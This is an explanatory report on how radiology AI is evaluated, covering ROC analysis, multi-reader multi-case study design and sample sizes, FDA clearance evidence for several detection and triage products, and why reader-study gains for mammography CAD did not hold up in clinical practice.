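A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) for every possible cutoff. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the share of pairs, each with one diseased and one healthy patient, in which the diseased patient is rated higher, with ties counting as half. The three diseased and four healthy patients here form 12 pairs. The diseased patient rated 90 is rated higher than all four healthy patients, the one rated 60 higher than three, and the one rated 30 higher than two, so the AUC is 9/12, or 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect reader would score 1.

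A more cautious radiologist who ranked these patients in the same order would have the same AUC, even with a different threshold for calling an X-ray positive. This makes AUC useful for testing software, because a program that only led radiologists to call more X-rays positive would raise their sensitivity without improving their AUC. The FDA recommends an ROC measure as part of the main analysis, alongside sensitivity and specificity. It wants sensitivity and specificity calculated from the reader's actual decisions, not derived afterwards from the ratings. Gallas and colleagues kept each decision consistent with its rating by first asking whether the radiologist would recall the patient, then asking for a score on a separate 101-point scale for that answer.

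Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015) criticise the use of AUC. In data from a study of detection software for CT scans of the colon, they found that readers' ratings clustered in two groups. Because few ratings fell in between, much of each fitted curve ran through regions without any patients, and the AUC depended on the fitting method. They also object that AUC ignores how common the disease is and how much worse a miss may be than a false alarm. They prefer net benefit, which subtracts false alarms, weighted by the harm they do, from correct detections.

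The objection about clinical meaning is hard to dismiss. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* reports a modest rise in AUC and no significant change in diagnostic accuracy. An AUC gain of 0.04 means that readers correctly rank four more of every hundred pairs of cases with and without disease, and patients benefit only if some of those changes alter a decision. AUC is a good measure of whether software gives readers useful information, but sensitivity and specificity come closer to measuring what readers do with it, provided the study has enough cases to estimate them well.

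### Why both readers and cases count as samples

Suppose our study has 12 radiologists and 200 X-rays, which makes 2,400 readings in each arm. These readings are correlated, because nearly every radiologist will spot an obvious nodule, and a timid radiologist will be timid on every case. Treating them as 2,400 independent observations would make the result look much more precise than it is.

In the mammography studies by Gallas and colleagues, individual radiologists' sensitivity ranged from 40% to 100%, and their specificity from below 10% to 80%. A different group of radiologists or a different set of mammograms would therefore have produced a different average. A multiple-reader, multiple-case (MRMC) analysis includes both sources of variation in the margin of error. The FDA prefers a fully crossed design, in which every reader reads every case. This design gives the most statistical power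 for a given number of cases.

Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, show what this costs with data from a real study. Five radiologists had looked for tears in the wall of the aorta on two kinds of MRI scan from 114 patients. The AUCs differed by 0.044, just short of statistical significance. Hillis and Schartz then calculated how many patients a new study with five readers would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05:

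| What the conclusion covers | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| Similar readers and similar patients | 213 |
| These five readers, similar patients | 126 |
| Similar readers, these patients only | 166 |

Smaller studies are legitimate, but they answer narrower questions. A hospital considering the software wants to know about its own radiologists and patients, who did not take part in the study. Even with 2,000 patients, a study with only three readers would not support a conclusion about radiologists in general, because three is too small a sample. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers and preferably more. Gallas and colleagues suggest that each should read at least 20 diseased and 20 healthy cases.

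### The Obuchowski-Rockette model

The most widely used MRMC analyses rest on a model that Obuchowski and Rockette published in 1995. It starts with one AUC for each reader in each arm and splits it into parts:

θ̂ᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

- θ̂ᵢⱼ is the estimated AUC of reader j in arm i. Let i be 1 with the software and 2 without it.
- μ is the overall average AUC.
- τᵢ is the average effect of arm i, so τ₁ − τ₂ is the gain the company hopes to find.
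- Rⱼ is how much better or worse reader j is than average. Its variance is σ²_R.
- (τR)ᵢⱼ allows the software to help some readers more than others. Its variance is σ²_TR.
- εᵢⱼ is the remaining error, which comes from the particular cases in the study and from a reader's own inconsistency. Its variance is σ²_ε.

The errors are correlated because they all come from readings of the same X-rays. Cov1 is the covariance between one reader's errors in the two arms. Cov2 is the covariance between the errors of two readers in the same arm, and Cov3 is the covariance between the errors of two readers in different arms.

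Each reader's estimated gain is their aided AUC minus their unaided AUC. The terms μ and Rⱼ cancel, so a study can include both strong and weak readers without harming the estimate. The variance of one reader's difference is 2(σ²_TR + σ²_ε − Cov1). Cov1 reduces this variance because an easy set of cases raises both of that reader's AUCs, and the subtraction removes much of this shared effect.

The next step is to average over r readers. Their differences are not independent, since they all read the same cases, and any two of them have a covariance of 2(Cov2 − Cov3). Adding up r variances and r(r − 1) covariances and dividing by r² gives the variance of the average difference:

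Variance = (2/r)[σ²_TR + σ²_ε − Cov1 + (r − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)]

If the study happens to include many nodules that the software marks unusually well, every reader's measured gain will be too high, and recruiting more readers won't correct the error.

### How large a study it takes to detect a gain of 0.04

Let σ²_TR = 0.0002, σ²_ε = 0.0009, Cov1 = Cov2 = 0.0004 and Cov3 = 0.0003, which are plausible values close to those from the aorta study. Because σ²_TR is half the variance of readers' true gains, those gains have a standard deviation of 0.02. If the average gain is 0.04, about 95% of radiologists have a true gain between just above 0 and 0.08.

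With 12 readers, the sum in the brackets is 0.0002 + 0.0009 − 0.0004 + 11 × 0.0001, which equals 0.0018. Multiplying by 2/12 gives a variance of 0.0003. Its square root, the standard error, is about 0.017.

The company can improve on this by doubling the number of readers or cases. Doubling the cases halves σ²_ε and all three covariances but leaves σ²_TR unchanged, because adding X-rays does not reduce the differences between radiologists. The last two columns of the table use Hillis and Schartz's formulas for significance and power (the chance that a study detects a real effect).

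| Design | Standard error | Smallest gain that would be significant | Chance of detecting a true gain of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 readers | 0.017 | 0.034 | 63% |
| 24 readers, same cases | 0.016 | 0.031 | 71% |
| 12 readers, twice the cases | 0.013 | 0.026 | 86% |

The first study would fail more than a third of the time even if the product works. Adding twelve radiologists improves the odds only slightly, while doubling the cases improves them much more and requires the same number of readings. With these values, the standard error could not fall below 0.014 however many readers were added, because they would all read the same set of X-rays. Adding readers would help more if the software's benefit varied more from reader to reader, since only more readers can reduce the contribution of σ²_TR.

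These figures are realistic. The confidence interval from the OsteoDetect study, which also had 24 readers, implies a standard error of about 0.016. Studies can be much smaller when investigators expect a large effect. *Impact of e-ASPECTS software on the performance of physicians* describes a study planned for 10 readers and 54 patients, enough for 80% power if the gain was 0.095. Detecting a gain of 0.04 with the same power requires the variance of the estimated gain to be five to six times smaller.

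Showing that a device doesn't reduce accuracy can take a larger study than showing that it improves accuracy. The maker of a drafting device meant to save time without loss of accuracy would need a noninferiority test, in which it chooses a margin in advance and shows that any loss of accuracy is smaller than that margin. If the margin is an AUC of 0.03 and the device truly makes no difference to accuracy, the 12-reader study would have only about a 40% chance of success by the method of Hillis and Schartz. Doubling the number of cases would raise that to about 63%.

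### What the design assumes

Every step so far has depended on someone naming the abnormality. Our company knew which X-rays to add, what the experts should look for and what counted as a hit because its software marks only nodules. If a manufacturer makes separate claims about several findings, the FDA expects a statistical correction because each additional claim is another chance to get a positive result by luck. This correction is manageable for four categories, but much less so for a model with no fixed list of findings.

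ROC analysis also requires each case to be labelled as diseased or healthy, even when experts disagree. If two of three experts call a shadow a nodule and one doesn't, a majority vote labels it a nodule, just as if all three had agreed. The FDA recommends widening the confidence interval to reflect such disagreement where appropriate, but the score is still calculated as if the label were certain.

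Radiologists do not normally rate a chest X-ray on a scale from 0 to 100, so the FDA wants makers to train readers to use the scale. In an ordinary report, a radiologist might write "possible small nodule, suggest CT", and the investigators would have to decide what number that represents before they could calculate an AUC. Sensitivity and specificity can be calculated without the scale, but readers must then make a yes-or-no decision.

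Finally, the device has to stay fixed, because τ₁ in the model stands for the effect of one program used in one way by all the readers. The FDA therefore expects the maker to freeze the algorithm before running it on the test cases. A maker that wants to use those cases again should log every use of the data, limit how often any case appears, and set up a "firewall" that lets its developers see only summary results.

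## What cleared devices were tested on

Public records show a reader study for only a small minority of the radiology AI on the American market. When the FDA clears a device, it usually publishes the maker's own summary of the evidence, and several research groups have counted the kinds of test in hundreds of these summaries. The counts show how little the public can learn about most products. They don't support very well the conclusion, which critics sometimes draw from the lowest counts, that the FDA let companies skip testing with doctors.

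### Counting the tests in FDA summaries

Sivakumar and colleagues found summaries for 717 radiology devices that the FDA authorised between November 1995 and June 2024. Of these devices, 208 (29%) had clinical testing, 56 (8%) had testing with a human in the loop, and 33 (5%) had prospective testing, which follows patients forward from the start of a study. Six had all three. Oddly, only 15 of the 33 devices with prospective testing were counted as having clinical testing.

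A second count, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), examined 903 AI devices from every field of medicine and found a "clinical performance study" for 505 of them (56%). The makers of 218 devices stated that they had done no such study, and for the other 180 it was unclear from the documents. Of the 903 devices, 692 were for radiology. Even if all 211 devices from other fields had a clinical study, at least 294 of the radiology devices (42%) must have had one too. That is well above the 29% in the first count, although the two counts covered largely the same devices.

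The two groups probably meant different things by "clinical". If a company runs its software on old scans from real patients and no clinician uses the output, the test is clinical only under some definitions. Innolitics' *a2z-Unified-Triage*, a database entry for a product that flags emergencies on CT scans, describes a single test of the software both as a "Retrospective multi-site clinical cohort study" and as "Bench testing only". A device may therefore have "clinical" evidence even if the only doctors involved in the test were those who labelled the cases.

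The human-in-the-loop figure is closer to a count of reader studies, but it can also include other tests, such as one in which a technician corrects an outline drawn by the software. That test doesn't measure whether doctors read images better.

Every count is uncertain because the summaries have gaps. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers the summaries of 691 devices that the FDA cleared up to July 2023, about three-quarters of them for radiology. The summaries gave no study design for 323 devices (47%) and no sample size for 368 (53%). Only 166 gave the device's sensitivity, and only 43 gave an AUC. Among those that gave a sample size, the median was 300 and the range was 5 to 374,160.

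Reporting has improved somewhat, but most summaries still omit measures of efficacy. Lin and colleagues found such measures in 36% of the summaries from 2021 onwards, up from 24% of the earlier ones. A device may have been tested even if its summary gives no results, since the FDA's reviewers see the full submission and the public sees only the summary. But a hospital choosing between two products has to rely on the summaries.

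### Did makers skip reader studies?

Sivakumar and colleagues point out that doctors use most of these devices, yet only 56 makers reported testing theirs with a human operator. This is a fair criticism of the rules, but it is weaker as a claim that companies avoided a test the FDA required, because many of them were not required to run one.

Many of the 717 devices are software that cleans up images, outlines organs or takes measurements. In most years, the most common product code among the AI devices was one of two for image management and processing, a category whose rules never required reader studies. Triage software didn't need reader studies either, and makers updating their own detection software could sometimes avoid running a new one.

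Sivakumar and colleagues don't report the share of CADe and CADx devices, which mark or characterise abnormalities, that had a reader study. That share would be more useful than their total of 56 human tests, which could fit a high or a low share. Suppose all 56 were reader studies of these devices. If 70 of the 717 devices were CADe or CADx, 80% of them would have had the reader study expected under the rules. If 250 were, the share would be only 22%.

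Individual clearances give some idea of which is closer to the truth. The four programs below all mark suspicious areas on chest X-rays, and each maker ran a reader study.

| Device | Readers | Cases | Change in readers' score with the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest-CAD | 24 clinicians | 238 | AUC from 0.836 to 0.894 |
| qXR-Detect | 18 radiologists, emergency doctors and family doctors | 301 | AUC from 0.847 to 0.872 |
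| DeepTek CXR Analyzer | 24 radiologists | 300 | wAFROC from 0.821 to 0.893 |
| ChestView US | Radiologists and emergency doctors | 240 | AUC up by 0.034 to 0.158, depending on finding and reader |

The figures for Chest-CAD and qXR-Detect come from their entries at Innolitics. The wAFROC score in Innolitics' *DeepTek CXR Analyzer v1.0* resembles an AUC but also accounts for whether the reader marked the right place, so its size isn't comparable with the others. The same pattern holds outside chest imaging. DeepHealth tested its prostate software with 12 readers and 250 cases, according to Imaging Technology News (2026).

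These five products aren't a random sample, so they can't establish what share of devices had reader studies. But they suggest that reader studies are routine for software that marks abnormalities, and that the 8% figure is low mostly because much radiology AI does something else. Under-reporting is also less likely to explain a missing reader study than a missing sample size. A successful reader study is expensive and makes good advertising, so a company has strong reason to include it in the summary.

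The ChestView US study is the most instructive of these for a product that covers many findings. Innolitics lists a separate gain for each finding. With the software, emergency doctors' AUC rose by 0.099 for consolidation and 0.127 for abnormalities of the space around the lungs, while radiologists' AUC rose by 0.059 and 0.034. A single average would have hidden the differences between findings and between the two groups of doctors. The Chest-CAD entry gives one AUC for suspicious areas of every kind, which could rise even if the software made readers worse at detecting a rare finding.

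### Registered trials, patient outcomes and European products

Reader studies measure what doctors conclude from images, not whether patients live longer or avoid complications. Evidence on patient outcomes is much scarcer. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for it across all AI devices the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They looked up the trial numbers from each device's FDA web pages on ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American register of trials, and searched for published papers on patient outcomes. Only 34 devices had a registered trial. Twelve of those trials had posted results, and three used an outcome such as death, serious illness or ability to function as the main measure.

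For radiology, the count was 3 registered trials among 1,059 devices. This almost certainly underestimates how many products have had prospective testing. Sivakumar and colleagues had already found 33 radiology devices with prospective tests in a smaller set, so most such tests evidently have no registration number on the FDA's pages. The method would also miss many trials that began after clearance. In another respect it overcounts, because Abulibdeh and colleagues describe the 34 trials as prospective, but their own breakdown classes four as retrospective.

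The finding about patient outcomes is more reliable, because Lin and colleagues reached a similar one by a different method. They read the summaries themselves and found patient outcomes in 3 of 691. The public evidence for AI devices the FDA clears almost never includes patient outcomes, and the rules don't require them for products that help doctors read images.

Windecker and colleagues report that makers had reported a clinical study for 30% of the devices they later recalled, compared with 57% of the devices still available. This difference is only weak evidence that more testing would have prevented the recalls, because two-thirds of the recalled devices combined software with hardware, compared with about a quarter of the others. Scanners and monitors can fail for reasons unrelated to how well an algorithm reads an image.

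European regulators require clinical evidence too, but they don't publish it. So Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (*Artificial intelligence in radiology*, 2025) searched for peer-reviewed papers on 173 radiology products certified for sale in Europe by March 2023. They graded each paper on a six-level scale. Level 2 covers the accuracy of the software alone, level 3 covers its effect on radiologists' diagnoses, and the higher levels cover treatment, patients' health and cost.

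At least one paper had been published on 66% of the products, up from 36% of the 100 products in a 2020 survey. Only 31% had evidence at level 3 or higher, so no more than that could have had a published reader study. That is still more than the 8% in the American summaries, but the European figure includes research published years after a product went on sale, some of it by people with no tie to the company.

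Among the 85 products that appeared in both surveys, the share with evidence at level 3 or above rose from 20% to 43% in under three years. Much of the evidence on how software affects doctors therefore appears after hospitals have started using it. Of the newer papers, only 45% were independent of the vendor and only 16% were prospective.

### Aidoc's eleven findings

Three recently cleared devices are closer to a model that drafts whole reports, because each covers several findings and contains, or may contain, a foundation model. In January 2026 the FDA cleared a triage product from Aidoc that checks CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis for eleven urgent conditions. The summary that the FDA (2026) published with its clearance letter describes the algorithm as fine-tuned from a foundation model and locked, meaning it doesn't change in use.

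Aidoc tested each condition separately, using 280 scans from six American sites. Three senior radiologists determined which scans showed the condition, and roughly half did. Some scans appeared in more than one test, so the eleven tests used 1,769 different scans in all. Aidoc's preset target was an AUC above 0.95 for every condition. It also reported sensitivity and specificity, which were both above 80% for every condition. The last two columns below convert those percentages into numbers of scans.

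| Condition | AUC | Missed | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverticulitis | 0.999 | 2 of 146 | 2 of 134 |
| Abdominal or pelvic abscess | 0.992 | 7 of 139 | 6 of 141 |
| Appendicitis | 0.995 | 3 of 141 | 3 of 139 |
| Loss of blood supply to the bowel, or gas in its wall | 0.988 | 5 of 146 | 5 of 134 |
| Obstructing kidney stone | 0.986 | 9 of 150 | 4 of 130 |
| Small bowel obstruction | 0.974 | 7 of 154 | 5 of 126 |
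| Large bowel obstruction | 0.996 | 3 of 145 | 1 of 135 |
| Spleen injury | 1.000 | 1 of 140 | 2 of 140 |
| Liver injury | 0.999 | 2 of 140 | 2 of 140 |
| Kidney injury | 0.998 | 2 of 140 | 1 of 140 |
| Pelvic fracture | 0.989 | 5 of 143 | 5 of 137 |

These are very good results. ContaCT, the stroke alert from 2018, missed about one blockage in eight, while Aidoc's product missed 46 of 1,584 positive findings, or about one in 34. The comparison is rough because the two products were tested on different conditions and cases. Still, standalone accuracy on selected scans no longer looks like the main obstacle for this kind of software.

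The three radiologists only supplied the correct answers, and no reader used the software. As evidence of effective triage, Aidoc measured how long the product took to send an alert. The average was 45 seconds, compared with 10.7 seconds for its predicate, an earlier Aidoc product that flags tears in the wall of the aorta. Viz.ai had at least compared ContaCT with ordinary care instead of another program. Aidoc's summary does not report whether radiologists opened urgent scans any sooner, though it is reasonable to assume that an alert within a minute is faster than waiting for them to work through a long list.

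Testing each condition separately also doesn't show how often the product as a whole raises a false alarm, which a radiologist would notice at once. Each scan can trigger up to eleven alerts. The false-alert rates for the individual conditions range from about 0.7% to 4.3% and add up to about 27%. If these rates held for a scan with none of the eleven conditions, the chance of at least one false alert would be between about 4%, if the errors all fell on the same scans, and 27%, if they never coincided. If the errors were independent, the chance would be about 24%, even though the product could be right at least 95% of the time on every condition. The summary does not report the false-alert rate per scan.

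Companies also like standalone tests because they make it easy to report results for several settings. For each condition, Aidoc offers four alternatives to the main setting, which trade missed cases against false alerts. For kidney stones, one setting catches 96% of cases, and another catches 88% but gave no false alerts in the test. Reporting all five settings for eleven conditions took no new scans and no extra work from doctors, whereas a reader study would have needed readers to work with each setting in turn.

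### Seven findings on one set of scans

Two months before Aidoc's clearance, the FDA had cleared a similar product from a2z Radiology AI, which flags seven conditions on scans of the abdomen and pelvis. The company's study used a different design, testing for all seven conditions on the same 675 scans, which came from 643 patients at 12 sites. Two radiologists labelled every scan, and a third resolved disagreements.

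| Condition | Scans with it, of 675 | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute cholecystitis (inflamed gallbladder) | 77 | AUC above 0.95 | 0.985 |
| Acute pancreatitis | 99 | AUC above 0.95 | 0.994 |
| Unruptured abdominal aortic aneurysm | 76 | AUC above 0.95 | 0.995 |
| Acute diverticulitis | 76 | AUC above 0.95 | 0.995 |
| Hydronephrosis (swollen kidney) | 97 | AUC above 0.95 | 0.976 |
| Free air | 112 | Sensitivity and specificity above 80% | 89.3% and 88.6% |
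| Small bowel obstruction | 99 | Sensitivity and specificity above 80% | 88.9% and 98.1% |

Each condition again had its own target and result, and again no reader used the software. The shared set improves on Aidoc's approach because a scan with pancreatitis also tests whether the software mistakes the pancreatitis for an inflamed gallbladder. a2z could also have used the set to count false alerts per scan directly, but the Innolitics copy of the summary doesn't include that count.

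a2z had to show only 80% sensitivity for free air in the abdomen, which can mean that the bowel has burst. At the standard setting, the software missed 12 of 112 such cases and raised 64 false alerts. Innolitics' *Analysis of K252366 a2z-Unified-Triage* (2025) notes that both of a2z's thresholds are the usual ones for triage products and advises companies to match the thresholds their predicate met. a2z's predicate was software that finds bleeding on head scans. The thresholds therefore come from precedent, and they are not derived in the summary from how many missed cases would be acceptable in a hospital.

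Aidoc's clearance is a firmer precedent than a2z's because it is uncertain whether a2z's product contains a foundation model. The summary doesn't use the term. Innolitics infers one from the varied training data and the strict separation of training and test patients, but any careful developer would describe a conventional program the same way. In Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Clearance to a2z Radiology AI for Unified-Triage* (2025), a co-founder said the company had set out to build a "generalist system", which describes its ambition more than the product's technology.

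Innolitics, which sells help with FDA submissions, concludes from the a2z case that a device has to be narrow for the FDA to clear it, even if the model behind it is broad. It recommends starting with triage, where a standalone test is often enough. This is advice about the easiest way to get clearance, but it is consistent with what the FDA has accepted so far for both products.

The argument that triage software doesn't affect interpretation gets weaker as the list of conditions grows. Each of Aidoc's alerts names a condition and can include a preview of the relevant slice of the scan. A radiologist who gets an alert for appendicitis also learns that the software didn't flag ten other emergencies. Together, the eleven conditions cover a good part of what the radiologist would look for in a patient with abdominal pain, whereas a product like ContaCT covers only one disease. The absence of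 the other alerts therefore starts to resemble the negative statements in a draft report. Neither Aidoc nor the maker of ContaCT tested whether radiologists search less carefully after an incomplete set of alerts.

### DeepHealth's detection software

DeepHealth's Chest XRay, the third of these products, can't rely on the triage argument because it marks suspected abnormalities on the image itself. Its regulation calls for evidence that readers perform better with the device. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) lists the findings the product covers but gives no number of cases, threshold or reader result, so the evidence behind the clearance can't be compared with Aidoc's or a2z's.

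DeepHealth could have run a new reader study, as the makers of the four chest programs above did, or tested its software side by side with an older product. It has access to a suitable one, ChestView, because it bought the program's maker, Gleamer (AuntMinnie, *DeepHealth secures FDA clearance, CE marking for neuro, prostate AI*). Before the purchase, Gleamer announced in March 2025 that ChestView had been cleared to detect several findings at once (Gleamer, 2025). If DeepHealth took the second route, the only evidence from doctors would come from those who used ChestView, a different program.

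The company also cites the model's use abroad. According to Imaging Technology News, European customers already use the same underlying model on more than 2.8 million examinations a year. That volume shows the software runs reliably at scale, but unless someone checked the cases afterwards, nobody can tell how many of its marks were right or what radiologists did with them.

DeepHealth's breast ultrasound software, cleared in July 2026, comes closer to drafting reports, since it supports the reporting of lesions as well as their detection and characterisation. *FDA Clears AI-Powered Breast Ultrasound Software from DeepHealth* (Hall, 2026) relays the company's claim that the software cuts radiologists' interpretation time by 37%. Supporting such a claim requires a test with radiologists, but the claim covers only one organ and one kind of abnormality.

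### What another finding costs

A foundation model makes it cheaper to build software for a new finding, but each finding still has to be tested. Both a2z and DeepHealth say they plan to add more findings. When Aidoc wanted to flag four further problems, including collapsed lungs and shoulder fractures, it filed another 510(k) with the FDA, and Innolitics describes the acceptance criteria as standalone results for each of the four. The FDA authorised a2z in advance to retrain its model and change parts of its design if the new version meets the same targets, but only for the original seven conditions.

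This approach requires more scans and more radiologist time as the list of findings grows. Aidoc used about 160 scans per condition, counting each reused scan once. At that rate, a product covering 100 findings would need about 16,000 scans, each read by three senior radiologists, and the company might struggle to collect 140 positive cases of each rare finding. This much testing data would be enough only for a standalone test of the kind that supports a triage claim.

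## Whether reader-study gains held up in practice

Mammography software has the longest record of any radiology AI, so it is the best test of whether evidence gathered before approval predicts what happens afterwards. ImageChecker, which the FDA approved in 1998, and its early rivals marked suspicious spots on mammograms for a radiologist to check. Researchers call this early software CAD, for computer-aided detection, and the FDA now calls it CADe. American radiologists came to use it on most screening mammograms, and registries recorded which of the women turned out to have cancer, so researchers could compare the gain expected before approval with the gain in practice.

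### The evidence for CAD before approval

The promised gain was large, but sources gave different figures for it. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System* reported that radiologists using ImageChecker went from finding about 80 of every 100 cancers to almost 88. According to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*, an FDA medical officer told the agency's advisers that the device could mark 31–44% more potentially positive mammograms for review. By February 2002, the official claim in the FDA's *Analyzer, Medical Image* (2002) was that ImageChecker could lead to earlier detection of up to 23.4% of the cancers found in women screened 9 to 24 months before.

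The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002) for a rival product, Second Look, shows how a maker arrived at such a figure. The maker collected earlier mammograms from 377 women with breast cancer that radiologists had originally read as normal or benign. Three radiologists reread them without knowing the outcome. Two others, who knew the outcome, confirmed that at least one of the three had pointed to the place where the cancer later appeared in 177 cases. The software marked 111 of these 177 missed cancers (62.7%).

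A correct mark helps only if the radiologist acts on it, so the maker weighted each one by the share of the three radiologists who had flagged the cancer. A cancer flagged by two of them counted as two-thirds of a cancer. The maker divided the total, 80.3, by 306, the largest number of cancers that could have been visible on the old films, and concluded that Second Look would reduce missed cancers by at least 26.2%.

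No radiologist in this study read a mammogram with the software's help. The 26.2% is a standalone result multiplied by an estimate of how radiologists would respond. That estimate rests on the assumption that a busy radiologist who sees a correct mark among many wrong ones will act on it as often as the three reviewers flagged the same spot unprompted.

A second study did involve users. Ten radiologists read 3,946 screening mammograms in the clinic, first unaided and then with the software's marks. They recommended further tests for 657 women before seeing the marks and for 20 more afterwards, which raised the rate from 16.6% to 17.2%. The FDA summary doesn't give the number of cancers among those 20. The same radiologists had recommended tests for only 13.3% of women in the months before the study. The summary attributes this difference to natural variation, which it describes as much larger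 than the software's effect. But the radiologists may also have read differently once they knew that software would check them. In that case, comparing two readings of the same mammogram would miss most of the change.

### Screening with and without CAD

Doctors adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) quickly once Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying more for it in 2002. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists used CAD on less than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001 and on 74% of those in the Medicare population by 2008.

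The first large study of community practice covered 43 facilities in three states from 1998 to 2002. After seven of them installed ImageChecker, radiologists there recalled 13.2% of women for more tests, up from 10.1%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. The number of cancers found per 1,000 women barely changed. The researchers estimated that CAD led to about 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer.

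That estimate is uncertain because only 156 women with cancer had mammograms read with CAD. Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues therefore analysed 1.6 million film mammograms from 90 facilities, 25 of which adopted CAD. MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* (2011) reports significantly lower specificity with CAD and no significant gain in sensitivity. The change was smaller this time, with recall rates of 8.4% before CAD and 8.9% after, according to NEJM Clinician.

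Lehman and colleagues then looked at digital mammograms, which CAD could analyse without first scanning a film. The study included 271 radiologists at 66 facilities. The table lists results without CAD before results with it.

| | Film, 1998–2002 | Film, 1998–2006 | Digital, 2003–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms in the study | 429,345 | 1.6 million | 625,625 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4%, then 84.0% | No significant change | 87.3%, then 85.3% |
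| Specificity | 90.2%, then 87.2% | 91.9%, then 91.4% | 91.4%, then 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 4.15, then 4.20 | No significant change | 4.1, then 4.1 |

None of the differences in sensitivity was statistically significant. The drop in specificity shrank over time, from three points in the first study to half a point in the second and none in the third. Better software may explain part of this, but radiologists may also have learned to ignore the marks, which would remove both the false alarms and the benefit.

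One difference that did persist was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. Lehman and colleagues found 1.2 cases per 1,000 women with CAD and 0.9 without. This cancer often appears as specks of calcium, which CAD marks well. Some of these lesions would never have harmed the woman, so finding more of them is a doubtful gain when the rate of invasive cancers stays the same.

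### Could these studies have missed a benefit?

Robert Nishikawa, a CAD researcher then at the University of Chicago, argued that most studies of CAD in practice used the wrong measure, the cancer detection rate. AuntMinnie's *CARS flawed methodology invalidates many breast CAD studies* (2011) gives his example. Suppose 100 new cancers appear each year, and radiologists miss 20 of them but always find those 20 at the next annual screening. They then find 100 cancers a year, 80 new and 20 left over from the year before. If CAD halves the misses, they find 110 in the first year, 90 new and 20 left over. From the second year on, only 10 are left over, so the total returns to 100, even though CAD is still halving the misses.

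This is a good argument, and it affects sensitivity too. The American studies counted a cancer as missed only if a doctor diagnosed it within a year of screening. A cancer not diagnosed until the next annual mammogram often wouldn't count, even though the makers of ImageChecker and Second Look had promised to catch such cancers sooner.

To address this problem, Nishikawa proposed looking at the size and stage of the cancers, since CAD should catch them earlier. Fenton and associates did this in their 2011 study. The odds that an invasive cancer was at stage I were 0.97 times as high with CAD as without it, and the odds that it measured 15 mm or less were 0.92 times as high. Neither difference was significant, and both slightly favored reading without CAD. Nishikawa's argument is also not a reason to discount the extra recalls.

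Nishikawa preferred sequential studies, in which each radiologist answers before and after seeing CAD's marks. Across seven of these, CAD raised cancer detection by 9.3% and recalls by 12.4%. These studies avoid comparing different women or different years, but Nishikawa acknowledged the design's usual weakness, which is that a hasty first reading exaggerates CAD's benefit. He also described the opposite bias, in which radiologists read extra carefully to avoid looking bad in the published results.

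Another objection is that facilities with CAD served different women. In the digital study, 34% of the mammograms read without CAD came from Asian or Pacific Islander women, against 7% of those read with it. Lehman and colleagues adjusted for race, age and several other factors. They also examined 107 radiologists who had worked both ways, and the result was worse for CAD, with sensitivity of 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. This comparison removes differences in skill between radiologists, but only 45,990 of the mammograms were read without CAD, or roughly 230 cancers at the study's overall cancer rate. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about the finding, and it is too weak to prove that CAD made radiologists miss cancers.

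The case against a large benefit is much stronger. The three studies differ in period, technology and method, and none of them shows radiologists finding more invasive cancers with CAD.

### Why reading in a study differs from reading at work

Radiologists perform differently in a laboratory even without any software. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) asked nine experienced radiologists to reread mammograms that each had interpreted in the clinic. They enriched this set with cancers and mixed in a second set common to all nine. The radiologists did significantly better in the clinic, and their results there varied less from one person to the next.

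If the laboratory lowers readers' scores equally with and without software, the measured gain is still correct. But readers who do worse than usual also leave more cancers for the software to catch, which may inflate the gain. Lower laboratory scores distort the results more when a study compares software directly with radiologists. According to *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, AI beat the radiologists in reader studies of ordinary mammograms, with a combined AUC of 0.87 against 0.81. When researchers compared AI with the original clinical readings of consecutive women, the two performed about equally well. Part of AI's apparent lead in the reader studies may have come from radiologists reading less accurately in the laboratory than in the clinic.

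The cancer rate also matters. Gallas and colleagues found that radiologists call more mammograms positive when cancer is common in the set. A low rate also makes each CAD mark less likely to be correct. Yeager's *In CAD We Trust?* gives Nishikawa's estimate for ordinary screening. Among 1,000 women, about four have cancer, and the radiologist may miss one. CAD places about two false marks on each woman's four images, so the radiologist has to dismiss some 2,000 false marks to benefit from one correct one.

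By comparison, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a reader study, included 120 cases, 31 of them women whose cancers were found after a negative screening. The software made 340 marks and pointed to the cancer in 16 of those women, so readers saw about 20 wrong marks for each missed cancer it caught. A radiologist in that study had good reason to take every mark seriously, but would learn to ignore them if there were a hundred times as many false marks per useful one.

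The third difference is the order of reading. The FDA approved ImageChecker and Second Look as second readers, whose marks the radiologist was supposed to look at only after reading the whole mammogram and making a decision. According to Second Look's labelling, a mammogram without marks needed no second look. The FDA accepted that the software would not increase missed cancers "when Second Look™ is used as labeled". On that assumption, CAD can only add findings.

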